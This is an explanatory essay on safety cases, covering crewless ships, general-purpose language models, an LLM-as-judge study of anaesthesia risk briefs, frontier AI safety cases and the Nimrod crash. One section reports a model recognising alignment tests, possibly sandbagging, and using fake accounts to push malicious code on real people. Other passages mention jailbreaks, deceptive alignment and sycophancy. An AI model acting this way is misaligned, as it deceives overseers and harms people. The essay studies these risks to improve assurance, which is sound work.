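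Twomey points out that the IMO has little power to regulate operations centres on land, and that a ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) has no authority over a building in another country. The Code partly works around this by requiring a centre to have a separate certificate for each ship it controls. If one certificate lapses, the issuing authority should review its other certificates for the same centre, but the Code has no provision for alerting other countries. A centre that controls ships under three flags could therefore lose one country's approval after a failed inspection while the other two countries' certificates remain valid.

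## General-purpose language models in safety-critical services

A company that releases a large language model knows much less about how it will be used than the builders of a crewless ship, who know the ship's purpose even if they can't predict every port it will visit. One person may use the model to write a wedding speech, another may ask it about a medicine's side effects, and a hospital may build it into software that summarises patients' records. Because safety depends on context, the company can't argue that its model is safe in the way that a lift is safe for eight people in an office building.

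Regulators still have to decide what to do when people use a general-purpose model for something risky. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration has said that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes the two options this leaves developers. They can stop users from seeking health support through their products, or they can demonstrate, with a safety argument, that the products are safe for that use. The first option is hard to enforce because a user might mention chest pain while asking for a recipe.

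### How the pattern works

In the BIG Argument, this argument belongs in the general-purpose module, which Habli and colleagues adapted from Clymer and colleagues' 2024 scheme. A developer would fill it in as follows:

1. Define the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
2. List the model's capabilities.
3. For each capability, argue either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that safeguards reduce the risk enough.
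4. Attach the evidence, such as test results and independent audits.

The safeguards can be restrictions outside the model that would prevent harm even if it misbehaved, training that makes the model trustworthy, or oversight by "credible AI advisors", meaning other AI systems whose judgement people have good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues ordered these options by how dangerous the model's capabilities are. A developer can rely on inability while a model is weak, but needs the other arguments once it can do serious damage. Habli and colleagues redrew the scheme in GSN and added context nodes that require the developer to define "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors".

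The two routes suit different capabilities. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that a non-expert makes a biological weapon with the model's help. The developer could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of the task. If the model makes no difference, the developer has some evidence that it is unable to help.

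Suppose a patient is harmed because a summary left out an important fact. An argument that the model is incapable of causing this harm cannot work, since any model that can write a summary can leave something out. The developer, or more likely the hospital, has to argue that safeguards will catch the omission.

The second step is difficult. Habli and colleagues complain that people who write about capabilities rarely define the word. They cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Nobody can list that full range for a language model, so the developer would need a confidence argument for the list of capabilities, for the same reason that a car company needs one for its list of hazardous scenarios.

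Habli and colleagues' only worked example for this module is the testing of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes in 2024, before its release. The tests covered its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, could make the model assist with harmful requests. In the pattern, this result counts against a claim that the safeguards reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues point out that technical safeguards are only one of several layers of protection, but a developer who relies on the other layers has to name them and show that they work.

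A hospital should also check what a developer's safety results measure. In traditional engineering, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns harm from the surroundings to the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) notes that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for both. A high "safety" score may therefore reflect only how well a model resists misuse.

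### A drug hidden in the patient's record

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to justify using a language model in a hospital. Its example is the risk assessment an anaesthetist needs before an operation. The study is an illustration, not a finished safety case, and it does not fill in the BIG template, although Habli and Hawkins worked on both papers.

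The test hazard involves bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs permanently sensitive to the high levels of oxygen anaesthetists routinely give. Patients given that oxygen may develop severe lung damage even years after taking the drug, and many of the patients in reported cases died. Staff at one hospital used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, but in an electronic record the warning may be one of many flags.

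Clegg and colleagues built a small system of agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. A surgeon agent suggests an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the patient's record, writes a risk brief and selects which specialist agents to consult, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist. These agents then write their own briefs. An adjudicator agent compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100 for how well they agree. Researchers call this use of a model to assess other models' output "LLM-as-judge". It is appealing because it is fast, and human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of text that language models produce.

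The score combines five metrics:

| Metric | Weight | What the judge compares | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | How many of the specialist's risks are in the anaesthetist's brief | One risk can have several names |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief deals with every risk on a list of strict safety rules | A risk with no rule gets no check |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Whether statements match the record and give figures | Nobody has defined how many points an error costs |
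| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether the top risks are in the same order | A specialist sees only part of the patient's problems |
| Actionability | 10% | Whether the briefs agree on monitoring and on reasons to delay | Both briefs can recommend the wrong action |

A score of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium and 40 to 69 as low. If the anaesthetist's brief leaves out one major critical item, the critical items metric can't exceed 0.4, and the overall score can't exceed 69. The system then flags the case for a person to review.

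The second cap is essential. Suppose a specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist's brief includes nine of them, but the missing one is bleomycin. If the other three metrics are perfect, the score is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.79

A brief that could kill the patient therefore scores 79 out of 100, which counts as medium agreement. If someone has written a rule about bleomycin, the overall cap lowers the score to 69 and the brief goes to a person.

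Suppose the specialist agent misses bleomycin too. The two briefs then list the same nine risks, every metric is perfect and the score is 100. The judge measures agreement, and two agents running on the same language model may well share blind spots, as a car's two detectors can. This is the most serious problem in the design, and Clegg and colleagues recognise it.

### What the hospital's argument would lack

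Clegg and colleagues did not measure how often their system missed a risk, because the rate would depend on the model. That is fair for a paper about methods, but a hospital would need to know the rate for its own system and deal with several weaknesses in the scoring.

The simplest weakness is in the arithmetic. When Clegg and colleagues asked the language model how it worked out coverage, it gave a formula that divides the specialist's matched risks by all the specialist's risks. But the prompt the model had written for the judge did not contain it, so nobody could be sure that the judge was calculating coverage rather than producing a plausible number. Their remedy is to have ordinary program code do the calculation, so that a reviewer can check it.

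Clegg and colleagues describe coverage as a Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap, but their formula is different. It divides the number of shared risks by the number on the specialist's list, while the Jaccard index divides by the number of distinct risks across both lists. If the anaesthetist's brief has twelve risks, the specialist's has ten and they share eight, the paper's formula gives 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and the Jaccard index gives 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. The Jaccard index penalises the anaesthetist's brief for including risks outside the specialist's field, which the brief is supposed to cover.

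Code can't solve the problem of matching. In one case, the record and the anaesthetist's brief used different terms for the patient's blood oxygen level, and the judge had to recognise that they meant the same thing. A list of synonyms would help, but the hospital would have to test that the model uses it.

The more subjective metrics are even harder to apply. The judge "penalises" statements that the record does not support, but nobody has specified by how much, or whether a dangerous error lowers the score more than a trivial one. The specificity metric may even be counterproductive. If a brief says "low oxygen" without a number, an anaesthetist knows what to do, yet the lower score could trigger an unnecessary review. Too many such reviews would use up the time the system was meant to save.

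The team also had to shorten most of the specialists' instructions, because the agents were less consistent with long ones. The kidney specialist ended up with two critical rules, one about potassium and heart rhythm and one about blood clotting. As a result, the judge no longer checks for any danger whose rule the team deleted.

Omission remains the central difficulty. According to Clegg and colleagues, it can still be checked only by comparing the output with the source by hand. An anaesthetist who has to read the whole record to check the brief gains little from having it generated. A conventional search for the word "bleomycin" would be a useful independent check, and engineers know how to test one. But it would miss a record that says only "four cycles of BEP", a chemotherapy combination that includes the drug. The hospital could add such abbreviations to the search, and it would have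 to do similar work for every other danger that matters.

Other evidence about model judges is mixed. Clegg and colleagues cite a study of nuclear medicine questions in which a model's scores agreed only modestly with experts' judgements, though better than simple text comparison did. They also note that most of the successful uses in safety-critical work involve classification, such as deciding whether a conversation with a patient raises a safety concern. When a model only has to choose between two labels, it can't leave out part of the answer.

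The same circularity can arise during training, before a hospital uses the model. Developers often train a model by having another model judge which of its answers are better. Williams and colleagues warn that alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) may then be "effectively supervising itself". If the judge in training and the judge in the hospital share a weakness, neither will reveal it.

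Clegg and colleagues' score is therefore best used as an alarm. A low score is a good reason for a person to look at a case, but a high score is weak evidence that nobody needs to. A safety case that treated a high score as a substitute for the anaesthetist's own check would be unsound.

### What a buyer needs from the developer

In a BIG safety case, most of the evidence about the risk briefs would belong in the purpose-specific module, because bleomycin matters only for this task. But the hospital also depends on facts only the developer has, such as how it trained the model and what it tested.

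*What's Your Context*, a paper by Feakins and colleagues for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, covers teams in this position. Its examples of general-purpose models in safety-critical settings include conversational assistants for patients and software that explains a driverless car's decisions as it makes them. Feakins and colleagues argue that the development of these models can be too complex for established methods, which assume a specific context. The buyer of a closed model therefore has to consider both how the model was developed and the new setting in which it will be used.

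The hospital would benefit from something like the module that came with the lift's overspeed brake. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call the equivalent for AI a "component safety case". Their example is an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They studied the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, partly because Google DeepMind had published an argument about scheming that could serve as a component case. They found that developers generally do not make such cases available to customers.

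Without one, the hospital has to treat the model as a component of unknown quality and put all the safeguards around it. That may be possible for a risk brief that an experienced anaesthetist will read, but it is much harder for an assistant that talks to patients at home with no one supervising.

### York's criticism of frontier safety cases

Developers and government institutes have sketched safety cases for their most capable models, but mostly about catastrophes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that these sketches share little with the safety case method beyond the name. The main reason for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Feakins and colleagues point out that this reason no longer holds if AI developers leave out what those industries do.

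Feakins and colleagues mainly complain about timing. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a "deployment window" and focused on whether to release a finished model. A later proposal from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions development but divides the work into separate pieces, such as a safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues think this makes it harder to see how a decision in one stage affects the next. They also object to AISI's suggestion that arguments about a company's culture are relevant mainly for weaker models. A more capable and less transparent model would seem to need a careful organisation even more.

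Their second complaint is that much of the frontier work begins with a threshold for catastrophe, whereas engineers usually begin by asking what could cause harm and in what circumstances. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a wrongly specified goal, where it is unclear whether this is a hazard from the start or only once the damage could reach billions of dollars. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may cause psychological harm long before it causes a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot may make a user dependent on it over weeks or months without giving any answer that a safety test would flag.

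Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. They object that there is no reasoning between the evidence and the claim, but the lowest claims in their own diagram also rest directly on evidence. The template's fault is that "no risk" is far too broad a claim for any single test to support.

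The BIG Argument notes that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, and it suggests the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test as a way to handle this. But if the severity is infinite, no cost could be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the developer could never stop reducing the risk. The developer would need some other limit, such as a maximum probability that society is willing to accept.

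### Their own argument for a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues illustrate the approach they would prefer with a GSN argument. It has one branch for help with weapons and one for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Each branch is divided into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

They explain the reasoning for weapons step by step:

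1. The model's training data include dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter the data, but there is too much for them to remove everything.
2. The developers therefore train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, and it can make the model more sycophantic.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, they add deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
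4. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept what is left, including the extra sycophancy.

This improves on a single test before release because a reviewer can see why each measure is there, what it fails to do and who accepted the result. Measures from different stages also give the developer several chances to control the same hazard.

The argument's weakness is its evidence, which Feakins and colleagues take from published research, including studies of data filtering, jailbreak defences and monitoring for deception. These studies show that a method can work, but not that it worked on the model in question. In the lift example, this would be like supporting the claim about the door lock with a journal article on door locks instead of a test report. The argument illustrates how to structure a safety case, and a developer would have to replace all these references with results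 from its own model.

### Why developers start from capability

Developers work this way partly because they have to decide whether to release a model before they know who will buy it. A hospital can analyse the hazards of a risk brief, but nobody can analyse the hazards of every product that thousands of companies might build next year. Some capabilities are also dangerous in almost any product, so it makes sense for the developer to test for them once instead of relying on each customer to do it.

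A capability test can also give an early warning. If a model is close to being able to help with a biological weapon, the developer needs to know before release, whatever the model's intended use. The BIG Argument can include both this approach, which is better for deciding whether to release a model publicly, and York's, which is better for a hospital.

Other critics object to safety cases for frontier models altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they make people reason worse, because a researcher who sets out to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Greenblatt would rather companies collect and publish evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect such evidence, throughout development. Both could be right, since a process designed to gather evidence of risk can still turn into advocacy when a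 release date is near.

There is also a political objection. A company that can't make a strong safety case in time may well release the model anyway, especially if its competitors are less careful. On this view, researchers should focus on reports that would alarm the public or a regulator when the findings are bad.

Supporters answer that writing the argument improves the writers' thinking. For example, a developer who has to justify the step from tests to real use will notice that a fault too rare to appear in testing could still occur regularly among millions of users. Many supporters think companies can already make reasonable arguments about misuse of current models, but concede that nobody knows how to make one for a system far more capable than people.

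### Safety cases inside the companies

The companies have since moved towards York's position on timing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour.

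In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further. OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. An argument that has to pass several reviews is closer to a through-life safety case than one written just before launch. It also covers the period when a powerful model is already in use inside the company, which release-based arguments miss.

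OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, with rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Their assessments are a promising source of evidence for a general-purpose module, particularly if the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

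The new safety cases do not yet give a hospital what it needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in Californian law and systemic risks as defined in EU law. A missed drug in one patient's record fits neither definition. The safety cases may become stronger for the dangers they cover and still leave the hospital to deal with ordinary clinical errors.

### When a model suspects a test

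Much of the evidence in any general-purpose module comes from watching how a model behaves in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This result makes such evidence harder to interpret.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so even an accurate report of good behaviour in tests may not show that the model will behave well in service. In GSN, the problem is in the arrow between the claim and the solution. It affects the argument from trustworthy behaviour most. It can also affect the argument from inability, if a model deliberately does badly in a test of a dangerous skill, and the argument from credible AI advisors, since developers have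 to test the advisors too.

A developer could lose much of the evidence for a model's safety by discounting tests that the model identified as possible tests. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving. By the same method as for the wildfire satellite, its developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the model's output identified 960 of them as possible tests and the developer discounts those, the remaining 40 support an upper limit of only about 7% (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even these 40 may be unrepresentative, and the model may have identified some of them as possible tests without its output showing this.

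The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model might routinely consider whether it is being tested and then act the same way regardless. But good test results are consistent with both this harmless explanation and a dangerous one.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack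 would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who found similar results in models from other companies, recommend against dismissing such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. The recommendation is sound, because a model that can wrongly convince itself that real people are simulated is dangerous. A safety case should therefore count misbehaviour against the model even if it suspected a test, and give little weight to good behaviour when it suspected one.

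Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the evaluation. Only the first explanation would support a claim of trustworthiness, so two competent reviewers could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

Developers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work. They can also rely more on evidence from development, as York recommends, although knowing how a company trained a model does not show what the model learned. Monitoring the model in service would provide the most direct evidence, but AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

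The hospital with the risk briefs is in a somewhat better position, because a model that overlooks bleomycin by accident will probably overlook it in tests too, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. The hospital can therefore still learn a lot from a large set of realistic records with known dangers. It should keep those records from the developer and include some that use the abbreviation "BEP", a chemotherapy regimen that contains bleomycin.

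## What makes a safety argument credible

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that carried very hot air through the lower fuselage. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

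### How the Nimrod safety case failed

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

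The engineers had listed the pipe as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had properly assessed it. In all, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

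The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes several of them:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in this area | The area had no such system | Anyone who looked inside |
| The hot pipe is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | Aircrew |
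| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings were already leaking 30 times a year in 1988 | Anyone who checked the leak records |

A reviewer could not have found these errors by studying the logic. The argument that relied on a fire suppression system might have been reasonable if the area had contained one. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who knew the facts worked at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, but none of them helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

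Haddon-Cave also warned about GSN. Because the top goal is that the system is safe, authors may start from that answer and work backwards. Diagrams can become too complex to question, and he had seen some that were yards long. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

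That last condition makes the method hard to criticise, because any failure can be blamed on the people who used it badly rather than on safety cases themselves. Companies will always have deadlines and engineers will always be tempted to trust an aircraft that has flown for 30 years, so a fair test has to include how well safety cases work under those conditions.

### Whether safety cases make anything safer

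The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. She also objects that engineers often write the case after they have finished the design, too late to change it, and that writing it becomes mere paperwork.

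A contributor to the online discussion *The Next Accident Awaits* argues that reviewers are as subject to confirmation bias as authors, and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument individually. The contributor prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

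Leveson also argues that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence, because offshore oil adopted safety cases because it was already dangerous. It would be better to compare similar companies under different rules, or the same companies before and after a change in the rules.

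Supporters have little firm evidence either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed it in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) and called it weak. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues, collected seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, such as that they organise information better than conventional methods. But it relied entirely on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Graydon later derived hypotheses that would be easier to test. Sujan and colleagues, including Habli and Kelly, had already pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation.

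Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that most other safety activities have the same problem, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. That is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer safety cases to prescriptive rules. Kelly, who developed much of the York method, had replied differently in 2008 by describing seven traps. One is the "apologetic safety case", in which authors make excuses for a design that is too expensive to change. Kelly thought safety cases add value if engineers start them early enough to influence the design and somebody has the skill to criticise them. This is plausible, but it also needs testing.

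### A study that could settle it

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to begin with a theory of how a safety case changes what engineers do and compare it with rival theories. They sketch a study of aircraft software in which teams would use one or more of three methods: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, or the documents that the usual aviation software standard requires. Researchers would interview and observe each team to find out how well it understood the ways its software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count the safety incidents the software caused over five years.

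One hypothesis is that a clearer safety argument reduces incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot but makes little difference for conventional wheel-braking software. If so, safety cases should be most useful for new kinds of system, including many that use AI.

The difficulty is that incidents are rare. Suppose aircraft without safety cases have N incidents, and safety cases halve that number over the same amount of flying. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error:

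N/2 ≥ 2.8 × √(N + N/2)

The smallest N that satisfies this is about 47, so a study would need roughly 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. Collecting that many could take decades if the study counted only serious incidents.

A quicker experiment would be to give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it. Half would write a safety case, half would keep a hazard log, and researchers would count how many of the hazards each team found. The researchers could also tell some teams that the design had been in service for 30 years, to see whether this made them less thorough. The results would show whether writing a safety case helps engineers notice hazards, but not how many accidents safety cases prevent.

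### Confidence arguments

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts most of the criticisms and proposes changing how engineers write safety cases rather than inventing another notation. Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example.

The method separates two kinds of argument that authors usually mix together. The risk argument covers the hazards and how the team controls them, such as what stops an insulin pump from giving too high a dose. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust part of the risk argument, for example by showing that the design document matches the pumps that leave the factory. Combining the two can produce a long document in which the main dangers are hard to find.

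An assurance claim point is a mark on the diagram that shows where a confidence argument belongs, like the black squares in the BIG Argument's system module. Hawkins also uses operational claim points, which link to arguments about what happens in service, such as whether users follow the pump's instructions. Some evidence for these arguments, such as audit reports, can't exist until patients have the pump.

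Some researchers prefer to calculate confidence as a number. In a report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique for doing this would give trustworthy results in practice. A number can also hide the reason for a doubt. An assessor who reads that confidence in the design document is 90% does not know what to check, but would know after reading that nobody has updated the document since the last change to the motor.

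### Searching for defeaters

A confidence argument still presents only one side, so Hawkins also asks engineers to look for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim but leaves open whether it is false. If the claim is that a pump never overheats, a burnt pump is a rebutting defeater, and a faulty thermometer in the test laboratory is an undercutting one.

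The timing is the main change. Each time the authors add a level to the argument, they stop and look for significant challenges before they go any further. They then have five possible responses:

- show that the challenge is invalid
- change the system or the argument
- add a confidence argument
- add an operational argument
- monitor the system in service for signs that the challenge is correct.

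In the pump example, one challenge is that a user might modify the pump. The developers dismiss this challenge because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof. That seems too quick, because the tests show only that the testers failed to modify it. Developers who write their own challenges may also prefer ones they can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each defeater. The record includes the reason for raising it, its possible impact and, if the developers dismiss it, their reason for doing so.

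A good defeater is also specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides each one into the flaw, the place in the argument that it affects, and the reason it matters. In one example, the flaw is that a safety argument for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. This assumes that the system always gives a timely warning. An engineer can respond by showing evidence that the monitor is reliable or by adding a second one, but would find it much harder to respond to a general comment that monitoring might fail.

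### One claim and two defeaters

The supermarket with the pavement delivery robots might claim that the team has identified all hazardous scenarios. The BIG Argument calls for a confidence argument here, among other places.

The team could adapt Hawkins's confidence argument to support the claim that the pump's list of hazards is complete. They would argue that the process for finding scenarios was rigorous and clearly defined, that qualified people followed it, and that others reviewed the results. The evidence would include workshop records, the participants' qualifications and the reviewers' comments. This evidence would show that competent people made a serious attempt to find every hazard, but it would not show that the list is complete.

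Suppose an assessor raises two defeaters:

| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who uses a wheelchair or a guide dog took part in the workshops | Undercutting | A second list from a group that includes such people and has not seen the first |
| In a trial, a robot stopped on a dropped kerb and a wheelchair user had to go into the road, but this scenario is not on the list | Rebutting | A new scenario and requirement, tests at real kerbs, and an explanation of why the team missed it |

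The second defeater shows that the claim is false as it stands. In a similar example from Hawkins, earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, but the hazard log did not include them. The developers deal with allergies by adding the hazard to the log and the risk argument, but they should also ask why their process missed a known hazard. If nobody had looked at the records of earlier pumps, the log probably has other gaps, so a rebutting defeater can also reveal an undercutting one.

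The supermarket can use the second list to estimate how many scenarios are missing from both, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the first group lists 40 scenarios and the second lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46 different scenarios, so about 4 are missing. If only 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 42 missing.

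The estimate is too low if both groups have the same blind spots or if some scenarios are much harder to think of than others. Both are likely, so the team should treat 4 as a minimum. The team can't list the missing scenarios, but it can limit the harm they cause, for example by keeping the robots to walking pace.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires safety case developers to either resolve each defeater or record it as a residual doubt and justify accepting the risk. The supermarket would have to record that some scenarios are probably missing and explain why the robots are acceptably safe anyway. Recording a doubt helps only if someone with enough knowledge and authority examines the decision to accept it. In the Nimrod case, BAE Systems had recorded H73 as open, and the project team then accepted it as tolerable without good reason.

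### Independent assessment

Having an independent assessor examine that decision may not be enough, since QinetiQ was also supposed to be independent. Haddon-Cave describes a similar weakness raised in evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

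A better assessor would choose a few important claims and compare them with the real system. On the Nimrod, an assessor could have opened the area around the hot pipe to look for the fire suppression system, and asked a crew when they used the pipe. These checks would have taken less time than reading the whole safety case and would have exposed two of its worst errors.

Independent assessors know less about the system than the people who built it, and the objection about regulators' expertise is strongest on this point. Confidence arguments help assessors see where the main argument depends on trust, but they can't replace technical knowledge. Kelly warned that organisations train people to write safety cases more often than to criticise them.

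Haddon-Cave wanted the services that fly military aircraft to write their own safety cases, since their staff know how crews use the aircraft. That would probably have corrected the factual errors in the Nimrod safety case. It would have done less to correct the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", which the Ministry of Defence's own team shared. A credible case needs operators who supply the facts and outsiders who don't share their assumptions.

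### What 22 York projects left out

Preston and colleagues looked for a similar gap in 22 projects from the York programme that preceded the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Seven were in health and social care, four in road transport, three in shipping, two each in manufacturing and aviation, and one each in mining, space, farming and quarrying. For each project, they asked where the researchers had taken a human-centred approach and where one could have helped. Such an approach considers how people, technology and organisations affect each other.

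Preston and colleagues found that only ASSIST, the ambulance project, had studied the wider work system, and they describe missed opportunities in other projects. Researchers working on robots that help people pick fruit had listed hazards and scored their severity, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had considered the whole system, so some hazards may have been missing. Researchers on another project, about handing control of a car back to its driver, called their framework human-centred and had involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues thought the project as a whole did not take a human-centred approach.

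The count of one depends on what the reviewers classed as a study of the work system. They also report that a project on automated vehicles used FRAM, which starts from how people actually work, and that three projects used another method that analyses a whole system and not just its parts. They class these as human-centred approaches to safety instead. A reviewer with a broader definition might have counted four projects.

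The review has other limits. Preston and colleagues do not give criteria for their judgements or report that two people assessed each project separately. They work at York, the Centre supported their research, and they plan to develop a human-centred framework, so a finding that projects need one suits them. But they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of York's own programme. The projects were research demonstrations, so companies that run real services may do better or worse. An outside team with published criteria should repeat the review.

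Even with these limits, the finding is a reason to be careful with York's case studies. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case did not know that crews used the hot pipe throughout the flight. A team that has never studied how people will work with its AI system could make a similar mistake, however well it tests the model.

### Reusable templates

Templates could help teams remember topics like this. Lee and colleagues propose a set for AI systems, with standard types of claim, argument and evidence. A claim can be about what a model can do, for example, or about a limit on what it does. Evidence can come from sources such as experiments, experts, mathematical proof or use in the field. They also offer patterns for four common problems, including how to argue for safety when there is no agreed correct answer to test against. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government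 contracts.

A standard vocabulary makes safety cases easier to compare, because two companies may mean different things by a "robustness claim". It can also make gaps more obvious. If the template has a place for field data, a team with none has to leave it blank or explain why.

The template for cases with no correct answer prompts a team to name a baseline, but it can't supply the evidence about that baseline that the argument depends on. For example, a team might argue that its system for making decisions about government contracts is no riskier than the officials who did the job before. The team would need to compare the system's decisions with the officials' decisions, but nobody may ever have measured how often the officials were wrong or unfair.

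Templates also encourage one of Kelly's traps, forcing a system's problems into a familiar structure. Kelly thought organisations should worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look the same. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that engineers have reported very little reuse of argument patterns, especially between organisations, so there is little evidence that patterns improve the result. The hidden-hazard experiment could also test whether they do, by giving some teams a template.

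### Language models as reviewers

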